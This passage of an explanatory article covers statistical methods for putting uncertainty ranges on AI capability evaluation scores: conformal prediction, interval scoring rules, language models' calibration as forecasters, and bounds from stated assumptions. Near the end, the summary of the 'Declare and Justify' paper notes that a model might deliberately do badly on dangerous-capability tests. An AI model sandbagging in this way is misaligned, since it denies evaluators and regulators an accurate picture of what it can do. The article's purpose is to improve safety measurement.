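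Forecasters can reduce this problem by keeping separate records for different kinds of test, but each record then needs its own 19 errors to support a 95% interval. They can also make intervals wider for cases that look harder. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) does this with 90% intervals for ordinary qualities of a model's output, such as coherence. To check that unfamiliar inputs got wider intervals, the paper altered 20%, 40% or 60% of the yes-or-no features that describe an input. The intervals widened as the share rose, as they should, but they may still have been too narrow.

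### The next model is not a random draw

A forecast about the next generation of models breaks exchangeability. All nine old errors come from existing models, while the new model may have a different training method and scaffold and a much larger computing budget. If errors on the new generation are twice as large, the 80% interval of ±12 points will cover only those that would previously have been 6 points or less. Only five of the nine old errors were that small.

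*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows how the order of data affects coverage, using 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. The researchers predicted each value from earlier data, with intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes. The intervals contained 85.2% of outcomes with the records in their original order and 89.9% after the researchers shuffled them at random.

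Many checks of intervals for AI benchmarks resemble the shuffled version. The 80% intervals in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* did well on hidden scores, but those scores came from the same population of models as the visible ones. This is good evidence that the method can fill gaps in a table of scores, but weak evidence that it can predict the scores of future models. A better check would use only the results available on some past date to predict the scores of models released later.

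Errors in forecasts about the same model also tend to be related. If all nine past forecasts were about one model that turned out to be unexpectedly strong, the nine errors largely share that cause. They give the developer closer to one independent observation than nine, and errors in forecasts about the next model may have a different cause.

### Discounting old errors

One repair is to give recent errors more weight. In the method of Barber and colleagues, the forecaster chooses a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each past case before seeing the data, and that case receives the share

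*w̃*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ ÷ (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ + 1).

The new case gets the remaining share, 1 ÷ (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ + 1), and counts as an infinitely large error. The forecaster then adds up the shares, starting from the smallest error, until the total is at least 1 − α, and uses the error at that point. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Weighting recent errors more heavily reduces the effective number of past errors, which is a problem when the record is short. Suppose the developer discounts its nine errors by 10% for each step into the past, so that the latest has a weight of 0.9, the one before it 0.81, and the oldest 0.39. The weights add up to about 5.5, so the nine errors count as only five and a half. The 80% interval widens from ±12 to ±20 points, whatever order the errors came in, and there is no longer a finite 90% interval.

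In return, the forecaster gets a limit on how much coverage a change in the data can cost:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ *w̃*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ.

Here *d*ᵢ measures how much swapping case *i* with the new case changes the distribution of the list of errors. It is the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. If the cases are exchangeable, every *d*ᵢ is 0, so the weights widen the intervals without lowering coverage.

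When cases are independent and their distribution drifts slowly, older cases have larger distances, and the discount gives them less weight. If the distribution shifts by at most ε per step and each step back multiplies the weight by ρ, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε ÷ (1 − ρ). With a 10% discount (ρ = 0.9) and a drift of 1% per step, the loss is at most 20 percentage points, so a nominal 80% interval is guaranteed at least 60% coverage.

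A sudden break is worse. If *k* cases have arrived since the break, the loss of coverage is at most ρ^*k*. With ρ = 0.9, it takes 22 new cases to bring this limit below 10 points. For the first case after the break, *k* is 0 and all the coverage could be lost, so there is no guarantee. This applies to the first model trained by a substantially new method. Barber and colleagues accept that no method can guarantee coverage for a case that bears no resemblance to the past unless the forecaster makes further assumptions.

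These limits are worst cases, and the method did much better in simulations. In one, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly twice over 2,000 cases. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target had an average coverage of 83.5%, with steep drops after each change. Weighting the errors raised this to 88.4%. Also refitting the forecasting method with more weight on recent data raised coverage to 90.6%, with intervals about 30% narrower than the ordinary ones. But the discount in this simulation was 1% per step, which suits someone with hundreds of past cases, and few developers will have that many comparable forecasts of dangerous capability scores.

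### Widening the interval after a miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, take a different approach. They let the forecaster start with ordinary intervals and adjust the nominal level after every outcome:

α(*t* + 1) = α(*t*) + γ(α − err(*t*)).

Here α is the target miss rate, α(*t*) is the miss rate the forecaster uses for forecast *t*, and err(*t*) is 1 if that forecast's interval missed and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ sets how much each result changes α(*t*). With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers α(*t*) from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next interval is a 94.5% interval. Each success raises α(*t*) by 0.005, so nine successes undo one miss.

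This method needs no assumption about how the data behave. Over *T* forecasts, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) ÷ (*T*γ).

As *T* grows, the limit shrinks towards zero, however the world changes. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock market volatility, with a 90% target and a step size of 0.005. Its coverage stayed close to the target for all 12 stocks. Ordinary conformal intervals sometimes fell well short, as with the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

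For 20 forecasts, with a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.05, the limit on the difference between the actual and target miss rates is (0.9 + 0.05) ÷ (20 × 0.05), or 0.95. This allows any miss rate from 0% to 100%. Reducing the limit to 5 percentage points would take 380 forecasts. Stock prices provide a new outcome every trading day, but a developer that released four models a year and made one forecast for each would need 95 years to get that many. Forecasting several tests per model would produce more outcomes, but they would arrive together, too late to adjust the other forecasts for the same model.

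A closer analysis of the update rule lowers the limit to 5 misses in 20, but only because the method can give useless intervals. Suppose that every finite interval misses. After three misses, α(*t*) is below zero, and the method switches to intervals that cover every possible score. These can't miss, so α(*t*) slowly recovers until the method gives another finite interval, which misses again. After 20 forecasts, the developer has 4 intervals that missed and 16 that run from 0% to 100%, and has learned nothing about any of the models. Coverage is still 80%, not far below the target of 90%.

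*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds on average over the stream of forecasts. This is a major drawback for safety decisions because the interval widens only after a forecast misses, and that forecast might be for the model that crossed the danger threshold.

### Predicting larger and later training runs

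Bryant and Liu use conformal intervals for the kind of extrapolation a developer would need. They sort past training runs by computing budget or amount of data, fit their curve to the smallest 40%, predict the losses of the rest and record the errors. They raise the cutoff by 5 percentage points and repeat until it passes 85%. They take a 90% band from the collected errors, with separate limits above and below the prediction.

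This design is sensible because each recorded error comes from predicting larger runs from smaller ones, as the final forecast does. Holding back runs at random would mostly test the curve between points already used to fit it. But the same run can contribute an error at several cuts, so there are fewer independent errors than recorded errors. The largest past runs are also smaller than the one a developer wants to predict. Bryant and Liu show that the bands are wider where the curve fits badly, but they report no coverage rate. Even a reliable band for loss would not show how much a model with a given loss would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

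In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) does report coverage for forecasts of when an ability will appear during training. The ability is induction, in which a language model continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Before induction appears, a simpler component forms that reads the previous token (a word or piece of a word). Howe trained 30 very small models that differed only in their seed, the random starting value. Induction appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps, typically about 975 steps after the simpler component.

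Howe used 15 of the runs to measure the errors of a forecast that simply adds 975 steps. With 15 errors, the largest one sets the width of a 90% interval, and the resulting intervals were about 300 steps wide. They contained the outcome in all 15 of the remaining runs. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tried it on two new setups. The intervals contained the outcome in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the training data, and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. At 95% confidence, 15 successes out of 15 are consistent with a true coverage as low as about 82%.

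Further experiments showed that the rule had survived those two changes because neither had changed the pace of training. When Howe halved the learning rate (how far the model moves at each training step), the gap between the component and the ability grew to 2.27 times its former length. Halving the number of examples per step had a similar effect. A gap of 975 steps would become about 2,200, far beyond the fixed interval, which ended at 1,125. Howe then replaced the fixed gap with a multiple of the time the component took to form, and the new rule was right in 5 out of 5 runs at another learning rate. In this case, changing one ordinary training setting broke exchangeability, and Howe repaired the rule by understanding the cause rather than by reweighting old errors.

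These intervals also assume that the ability will appear at all. Howe made induction impossible in 10 runs, using a language that rewarded the simpler component for other reasons. The component formed in all 10, so the rule that relied on it alone raised 10 false alarms. A rule that also required early signs of the behaviour raised none. Howe points out that most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor, and that a leading developer typically has one training run rather than 30.

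### The same model with different settings

Coverage can fail even when the model and the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They used conformal prediction to produce a set of answers, rather than a range of scores, that should contain the correct answer 90% of the time. They tested 12 combinations of temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers, and the numerical precision of the model's weights.

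On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the answer sets had 90.2% coverage when past errors were measured with the same settings used to answer new questions. With different settings, coverage averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% for the worst combination. Coverage dropped less on a test of common sense, from 91.2% to an average of 82.7%, and by only a few points on a test of operating a phone. No simple ordering of the settings predicted how much a mismatch would reduce coverage.

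Mixing errors from all 12 combinations still gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro. Calculating a separate cutoff for each combination and always using the most cautious one worked in nearly every case, but it made the answer sets larger and protects only against settings the evaluator has tried. The exact coverage losses don't carry over to dangerous capability tests, because answer sets are not intervals for test scores. But an evaluator who records past errors with one scaffold and then forecasts results with another makes the same kind of mistake.

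### Trusting a model instead of a record

A forecaster with few past errors can use a statistical model to calculate the interval. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) fits one to the scores of 285 language models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. It describes each language model by four hidden skills, including mathematics and following instructions. A language model's level in each skill depends on its family's starting level, its size and its amount of training. To predict a score, the researchers repeatedly draw plausible values for all the unknown quantities and simulate a score from them, then take the middle 95% of the simulated scores as the interval.

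This gives a finite 95% interval even with fewer than 19 past errors. It can also show where the width comes from. Most of the uncertainty came from scatter in the scores rather than imprecise estimates. The intervals were widest on two hard reasoning benchmarks, where bigger models did not reliably score higher.

The weakness is that the coverage depends on how good the statistical model's assumptions are. Cai and colleagues held back several language models, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and write that nearly all the intervals contained the observed scores, but they don't give a rate. The training data included smaller versions of the same language models, so this tested predictions for larger versions within known families. Predicting the first member of a new family would be harder, because the statistical model would have no scores from which to estimate that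 family's starting level.

A forecaster can combine the two approaches by taking the central prediction from a statistical model and using conformal prediction to set the interval's width from that model's past errors. If the errors are exchangeable, coverage holds even when the statistical model is wrong, and a more accurate model gives narrower intervals. The forecaster still needs past errors, and the next generation of AI models can break exchangeability.

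### Dangerous capability results

No published work appears to apply conformal prediction to the results of dangerous capability evaluations. This conclusion is tentative, since developers don't publish all their methods and relevant work may use other terms. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) matches categories of AI risk with ways conformal prediction could help. It lists remedies for poor performance and some kinds of bias, but leaves the entries for security and misaligned objectives blank.

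Lack of data is probably a large part of the reason. Thresholds defined in words are another obstacle, because conformal prediction needs an outcome to compare with the forecast. If a developer misjudges whether its model could "substitute for" a researcher, for example, no later measurement shows by how many points it was wrong.

Conformal prediction is more promising for scores that evaluators already measure twice. Suppose a developer records each model's score on release, and again after outsiders have spent six months trying to raise it. Each increase is the error in a release score. After 19 models, the largest increase is a 95% upper limit for the next one, provided the next model is exchangeable with the others. After nine models, it is a 90% limit. If the largest of nine increases was 15 points, a new model that scores 30% on release would have an upper limit of 45%, below the danger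 threshold of 50%. This limit would include some of the error from weak elicitation, which a sampling interval leaves out. It would still be too low if the outsiders also failed to find what the model could do, or if the new model gained more from better tools than any of the previous nine had.

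## Scored forecasts and interval scoring rules

Conformal prediction is of little use when there are no comparable past errors, as with the first model trained by a new method. A knowledgeable person can still give a range for that model's score. The range has no coverage guarantee, but outsiders can record who gave it and grade the forecaster once the result is known.

A scored interval is a named party's forecast of a result that somebody will later see. Instead of writing "30%, plus or minus 14 points", the evaluator writes "we are 90% sure that an independent team's re-test in six months will come out between 20% and 55%". The second statement is harder to make honestly because a miss counts against the evaluator whatever the cause. An evaluator who allows only for sampling error will therefore tend to score worse than one who also considers other sources of error. This depends on the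 scoring rule, though, and some natural rules reward dishonest intervals.

### How to cheat on coverage

The obvious scoring rule, counting how often the intervals contain the outcome, lets a forecaster who knows nothing get a perfect result. The forecaster can reach exactly 95% coverage using only useless intervals, by giving the range "0% to 100%" nineteen times out of twenty and an empty range the twentieth time.

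Penalizing width as well as misses can still reward false certainty if the penalties are poorly chosen. Suppose a rule deducts one point for each percentage point of width and a flat 40 points for a miss. A very uncertain forecaster whose honest 90% interval is 66 points wide expects to lose 70 points, 66 for the width and 4 for the one-in-ten chance of a miss. Giving a single number loses at most 40. The forecasters who know least therefore do best by sounding certain. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses a paradox of this kind and attributes it to the scoring rule.

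One study recommends scoring forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs. It tested six rules on 16,015 weather forecasts of air pressure, each based on five runs of a weather model. The spread of the five runs was too small, so honest forecasts needed to multiply it by a factor above 1. The four proper rules gave their best scores at factors between 1.62 and 2.41. The other two rules, which were plausible but improper, gave their best scores at 0.05 and 0.02, which means forecasting with almost no uncertainty. Meteorologists had used one of these improper rules in earlier work.

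### The interval score

For intervals, the standard proper rule is the *interval score*, which goes back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. If a forecaster gives the range from *l* to *u* at nominal level 1 − α, and the outcome is *x*, then

*S* = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α)(*l* − *x*) if *x* falls below *l*, + (2/α)(*x* − *u*) if *x* falls above *u*.

Lower scores are better. If the outcome falls inside the range, the score is the width of the range. If it falls outside, the score is the width plus a penalty proportional to the size of the miss. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and each point of miss adds 20 to the score.

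Suppose two forecasters give 90% intervals for the next model's score on a test of 100 tasks. Forecaster A says 50% to 60%, and forecaster B says 35% to 80%. If the model scores 57%, A gets an interval score of 10 and B gets 45. If the model scores 72%, A misses by 12 percentage points and gets 10 + 20 × 12 = 250, while B still gets 45. A miss of 1.75 percentage points cancels the 35-point advantage A gets from the narrower range.

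Why is honesty the best policy here? Consider the upper end. Raising *u* by a small amount δ adds δ to the width for certain. It also saves (2/α)δ whenever the outcome lies above *u*. The expected change in the score is therefore

δ × (1 − (2/α) × P(*x* > *u*)),

where P is the forecaster's own probability. While P(*x* > *u*) is larger than α/2, this is negative, and the forecaster gains by going higher. Once it is smaller than α/2, going higher costs more than it saves. The best *u* is the point that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a probability of α/2 of exceeding, or the 1 − α/2 quantile. The same argument from below makes the best *l* the α/2 quantile. For a 90% interval, these are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the forecaster's belief, so shading either end can only worsen the expected score.

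The argument works for each end separately, so a regulator who worries only about underestimates can score the upper end alone. If the score is *u* plus 20 for each point by which the outcome exceeds *u*, the best *u* is again the 95th percentile.

Gneiting and Raftery also show that the score separates methods that coverage cannot. They simulated 100,000 forecasts of a quantity whose volatility changed at every step, and compared three ways of making 95% intervals:

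| How the method sets the interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the current volatility | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Gives the same range every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Minimises average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third method has the narrowest intervals and nearly perfect coverage, so it is the best by the standard of "narrowest interval with the right coverage". But it achieves this by shrinking the interval to a single point when volatility is highest, which is when a user most needs a wide one. The interval score ranks it behind the first method.

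A good interval score doesn't prove good coverage. If A and B face seven outcomes, six at 57 and one at 72, A wins with the lower total, 310 to B's 315, even though its coverage is 86%, below the nominal 90%. In the weather data, the 90% intervals scored best when the forecasters multiplied the spread by 1.72, but they needed a factor of 2.11 to contain 90% of the outcomes. The bell curve was presumably the wrong shape, which no single factor could fix. Evaluators should therefore publish coverage next to the score.

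Gneiting and Raftery also recommend the score for estimates of fixed quantities, such as a population average. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) objects that this swaps what is fixed with what is random, and assumes that no suitable score exists for confidence intervals. This dispute hardly matters for capability tests, because a model's true success rate cannot be observed and the forecast has to be about something observable.

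### Several intervals at once

One interval says little about the shape of a belief. The *weighted interval score* grades a median *m* together with *K* intervals at different levels:

WIS = (½ × |*x* − *m*| + Σ (α*ₖ*/2) × *Sₖ*) ÷ (*K* + ½),

where *Sₖ* is the interval score at level 1 − α*ₖ*. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to use it for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions from many research groups. Each group gave a median and 11 intervals, with levels from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the score the de facto standard in the field.

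If A's median was 55% and B's was 60%, the weighted scores at an outcome of 57% are 1.0 for A and 2.5 for B. At an outcome of 72%, they are 14 for A and 5.5 for B. The scores are in percentage points and behave like an average error. If a forecaster gives a single number with no uncertainty, the score equals the absolute error.

The score also splits into a part for interval width and parts for outcomes above and below the interval, which helps show what went wrong. Bracher and colleagues compared two flu models from the 2016/17 season. Their intervals were about equally wide, but one model's average score was 0.25 and the other's was 0.35, mostly because the second had larger penalties for outcomes outside its intervals. Both models' intervals were too wide, since their 80% intervals contained 100% and 88% of outcomes.

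For dangerous capabilities, the main worry is that the weighted interval score penalises forecasters too little for missing rare disasters. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened and is infinitely bad if that probability was zero. Some flu models did quite well on the weighted interval score and terribly on the logarithmic one, because they were accurate on average but gave far too little probability to extremes. Bracher and colleagues prefer the weighted interval score for epidemics, but concede that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate where a single bad forecast does serious harm. A missed bioweapons capability fits that description fairly well. However, the logarithmic score needs a full probability distribution, which most evaluators won't have. An easier remedy is to put more weight on the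 widest intervals, since the weighted interval score stays proper under any non-negative weights that the organisers fix in advance.

### Raw or logarithmic scale

Test scores run from 0% to 100%, but other measures of capability can grow exponentially. One is a model's time horizon, the human working time required for tasks that the model completes half the time. When forecasts of such quantities are scored, the choice of scale can determine which forecaster scores best.

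Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% interval of 1 to 10 hours for the next model's time horizon, another gives 8 to 24 hours, and the answer turns out to be 9 hours. Both intervals contain the answer, so on the raw scale their scores are their widths, 9 and 16. The lower score wins, which favors the first forecaster. If the scorer takes natural logarithms of the forecasts and the outcome, the scores are 2.3 and 1.1, and the second forecaster wins because the second interval spans a factor of three and the first a factor of ten.

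Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* for scoring epidemic forecasts on a logarithmic scale, and their argument also applies to capability forecasts. If the true time horizon is 8 hours, a forecast of 4 hours is off by 4 hours and a forecast of 16 is off by 8, though each is wrong by a factor of two. The raw scale therefore penalizes underestimating growth less than overestimating it, even though underestimating is the more dangerous mistake in this setting. On the logarithmic scale the two errors are equal.

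Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from seven models for 32 European locations over 92 weeks, using a logarithmic scale. This penalized models more for missing an upswing while case numbers were still low, and less for overshooting after a peak. The rankings changed, although a combined forecast ranked first on both the raw and logarithmic scales. Bracher and colleagues had defended the raw scale, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse error than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. The raw scale is sensible for hospital planning, where each death counts the same, but a regulator trying to anticipate when a threshold will be crossed cares more about the growth rate.

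An honest forecaster would report the same interval whether it is scored on the original scale or the log scale, because the logarithm preserves order. The 5th percentile of the forecaster's belief is still the 5th percentile after the transformation. The scorer does have to transform the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. Taking the logarithm of the scores instead is improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues it gave overconfident models the best scores.

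Low success rates raise the same issue. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is only 0.9 percentage points, but it gives an attacker ten times as many successes. A log scale would show that increase, but the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the scorer has to add a small constant first, and the choice of constant affects the ranking.

### Outcomes that come late or never

The most serious objection to scoring is that the outcome of greatest interest may never be observed. No one will give a model to a thousand would-be poisoners as an experiment, and if safeguards hold, we may never find out what the model could have done.

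Evaluators can instead forecast a substitute result that can be checked later, such as the same team's re-test in six months, an independent evaluator's result or the next model's score on a fixed test. The question has to specify the model version, tools, computing budget, grader and date, and whether refusals count as failures. The re-test should go ahead whatever the first result was, because re-testing only the models that looked alarming would provide little evidence about the intervals for models that looked safe.

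A stand-in can still mislead if the developer and the independent evaluator use equally weak scaffolds. Their results will agree and the forecaster will score well, but both teams will have underestimated the model. Good forecast scores on re-tests are evidence about danger only to the extent that the re-testers tried harder than the original team or used different methods.

A forecast can also change its own outcome. If a forecaster predicts that the next model will cross the danger threshold, the developer may add safeguards or remove hazardous material from the training data. The model then scores low, and the forecaster looks wrong even though the forecast was useful. Forecasting the model's score before safeguards are added removes part of the problem. Sealing the forecast until the result is in also helps, but a sealed forecast can't warn anyone. Forecasters can also make the prediction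 conditional, for example on the developer leaving the training data unchanged. Proper scoring rules still reward honest conditional forecasts, but nobody can score a forecast when its condition fails, and conditions will probably fail most often for the most worrying models.

### Incentives larger than the score

A proper score makes honesty the best strategy for someone who cares only about the score, but a developer with a product to release also cares about other things, such as avoiding delays. Suppose a developer honestly expects its next model to score 40%, with a bell-shaped distribution and a 90% interval from 25% to 55%. The danger threshold is 50%. If the developer reports 25% to 49% instead, its expected interval score worsens from about 38 to about 43. That penalty is trivial compared with a delay, and by the developer's own honest forecast, the result has about a five in six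 chance of being 49% or lower.

So scoring alone won't keep an interested party honest. It works better on people who have no stake in the release and whose reputation or pay depends on their record. If outside forecasters answer the same questions as the developer, a developer that keeps setting its upper limits just under the threshold will stand out even before the outcomes are known. Regulators could then put less weight on its intervals, which would give the developer a reason to care about its score.

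Overconfidence takes time to prove because interval scores are very noisy. Suppose two forecasters have the same bell-shaped beliefs, but one reports honest 90% intervals and the other halves their width, which cuts their coverage to 59%. The second forecaster's expected score is about 50% worse, yet they have a 63% chance of doing better on any single outcome, because most outcomes land near the middle, where the narrower interval scores better. Their chance of still being ahead is about 28% after four independent outcomes and 11% after ten. A developer that releases four models a year could therefore look good for a year with badly overconfident intervals.

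Scoring several tests per model adds few independent outcomes, and it mixes easy and hard questions. Forecasters often adjust for difficulty by dividing each score by a simple baseline's score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper, while Bosse and colleagues regard them as established and mostly harmless. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on business data, avoids the problem by fixing the scale from a reference forecast before the outcome is known, and evaluators could easily do the same.

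### Language models as forecasters

Language models can answer far more forecasting questions than any panel of experts, which makes their calibration much easier to measure. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions from the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025, and the questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. None of the models reached 90% coverage. The results include:

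| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, sampling error is about ±2.5 points for the best model. That is too small to explain the shortfall, but it could explain the order of the top few models. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals missed the answer twice as often as they should have. This is overprecision, the tendency to give too-narrow intervals, which psychologists also find in people. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and all of these models now have successors, so current figures may well be higher.

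Qin and Andriushchenko also computed interval scores on a logarithmic scale, which sometimes ranked models differently from coverage. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a better interval score. Sonnet 4.5 had wide intervals that still missed often. Coverage fell as the quantities grew, from above 80% for most models on answers between 1 and 10 to below 65% on answers above 100,000. Models widened their intervals when their estimates were worse, but not by enough. When the prompt didn't specify a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75.3% to 68.2%.

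Other studies found worse calibration on questions about existing facts. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for health, personality and labour statistics, and their 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Longer reasoning did not consistently help, whereas in QuantSightBench it helped most of the models that Qin and Andriushchenko tried it on. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small, older models on rough estimation problems. Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level barely changed its coverage, which was 63% for 90% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals.

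Both teams corrected most of the miscalibration with conformal prediction. Epstein and colleagues' intervals reached their nominal 99% coverage, and their average interval score fell by 54% even though the intervals were wider. A developer could apply the same correction to a language model's forecasts of test results, given enough resolved questions of a similar kind. But the correction assumes that past and future questions are exchangeable, and past forecasts about silver shortages and election turnouts are weak support for an interval about the next model's skill at cyberattack.

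The correction may also need redoing whenever the scaffold changes. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang et al., 2026) tested the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in five scaffolds. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice forecasts stayed between 69.5% and 72.3%. Its relative weighted interval score on numerical forecasts, where lower is better, was between 0.87 and 0.92 in four scaffolds and 4.15 in the fifth.

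## Bounds and stated assumptions instead of an interval

Sampling statistics, conformal prediction and scored forecasts all produce a range with a percentage attached. The fourth camp objects that the two ends of that range rest on different kinds of evidence. When a model solves 12 of 40 tasks and the evaluator reports 16% to 44%, the lower end rests on the 12 tasks the model solved. The upper end rests on the 28 it failed, and is meaningful only if the model couldn't have solved them, which usually nobody knows. This camp wants evaluators to report what the test proved and list the assumptions that any stronger claim needs.

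### Successes prove more than failures

If a model breaks into a practice network, it has shown that it can, and later tests can't overturn that unless the grader was wrong or the model cheated. A failure is much harder to interpret because it shows only that this test did not elicit the ability. The model may lack the ability, or it may have been held back by a clumsy scaffold, a small computing budget or a broken tool.

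The 12 successes therefore support the one-sided claim that the model's success rate on tasks of this kind is at least 18%, with 95% confidence and assuming the tasks are independent. Better elicitation can't make this claim false, because an attacker with better tools can always go back to the worse ones, but it could make an upper limit false. METR has reported a result in this one-sided form, giving one model's time horizon as at least 16 hours.

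A lower bound can still be far below the truth. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how far. They put danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples, and take the estimate to be the highest level that any test detects. A sensitivity *k* describes how likely the tests are to detect danger on each stretch of the scale. If *k* is constant, the probability that the tests have not yet shown a model to be past a given level is

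exp(−*k* × *d*),

where *d* is how far past that level the model really is. On average, the estimate settles about 1/*k* below the truth.

With the danger threshold at level 5, a set of tests with a sensitivity of about 0.5 has just under a 10% chance of still missing the crossing when the model reaches level 10. Tests four times as sensitive almost never miss it. Bova and colleagues then lower both sensitivities to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators lacked the resources for harder tests. The less sensitive tests now miss the crossing 40% of the time, and the more sensitive ones about 10%. If the threshold is above the level where sensitivity drops, both miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

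So a lower bound misleads most when the tests are no longer hard enough for the models. The estimates level off because there is nothing harder to pass, and a reader could easily mistake this for a slowdown in AI. Bova and colleagues' model is only an illustration. It assumes no false positives, and they concede that *k* is hard to infer for any real set of tests. They also leave upper bounds to later work, but a developer needs an upper bound to say that an AI model is safe.

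### What "not dangerous" assumes

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list what an evaluator must assume to get from failed tests to a safe model. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. For a model that already exists, there are three assumptions:

1. The evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, dangerous ones.
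3. The evaluators drew out what the model can do.

The second is easy to get wrong. For example, a model might fail to write an attack from scratch but still help a criminal a great deal by adapting a published one.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions when the risk is misuse by people. Evaluators only have to do better than the attackers, and they can give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. When the risk is a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify any of the assumptions, because the model might find ways to cause harm that no human thought of, or deliberately do badly on the test.

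Claims about future models need seven assumptions, some of which repeat the first three with more uncertainty. Two of the new ones are that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and that the gap between the two will be long enough for someone to notice and stop. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can predict how long this gap will be, or whether there will be one.

They want regulators to make developers publish and defend these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the defence. If the defence fails, they think nobody should draw conclusions from the results beyond the specific tests, and development of high-risk systems should stop. They also say several of the assumptions can't be justified today, so applying this rule literally would halt much of frontier AI development. Someone who rejects the halt can still use the list, but a list of assumptions is easy to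 copy from one report to the next, and it doesn't show which assumptions matter to the result.

### Six broken runs

*Partial identification*, a method from economics, shows how much a conclusion depends on each assumption. The analyst first works out what the data show under the weakest assumptions, which is usually a range, and then adds stronger assumptions one at a time to see how far each narrows it. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, proposes this as an alternative to *incredible certitude*, a term Manski coined for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can support. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) gives the example of an official estimate that a 2017 health bill would cut US federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years, which came without a range.

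Suppose that in six of the model's 28 failures, the test environment broke before the model could finish. The model might have solved none of those six, for a total of 12 out of 40, or all of them, for 18 out of 40. Its success rate on the test is therefore between 30% and 45%. The width of this range, 15 points, is the share of runs that broke. Running more tasks would not narrow the range if the same share broke, such as 60 out of 400.

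An evaluator who quietly drops the six runs gets 12 out of 34, or 35%. This is correct if the broken runs were like the others, which statisticians call data *missing at random*. An evaluator who counts them as failures gets 30%. Both are single numbers with an assumption hidden inside. Written out, the choices look like this:

| Assumption about the six broken runs | Success rate | A possible objection |
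|---|---|---|
| None | 30% to 45% | The range is wide |
| The model would have solved none | 30% | The environment failed, not the model |
| They were like the other 34 | 35% | Long, hard tasks break more often |
| They were no easier than the other 34 | 30% to 35% | Attacks that were working may have caused the crashes |
| The model was hopelessly lost in two of them | 30% to 40% | It might have recovered |

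Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls the trade-off the "law of decreasing credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions. The table is useful because a critic can dispute a particular row. The best response is to rerun the six tasks, if the budget allows, since data are better than any of these assumptions.

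Refusals raise the same problem. If GPT-6.2 Astra had refused one in five questions (an invented figure) on SecureBio's virology test, and its 61% score covered only the rest, its score on the whole test without refusals could have been anywhere from about 49% to 69%.

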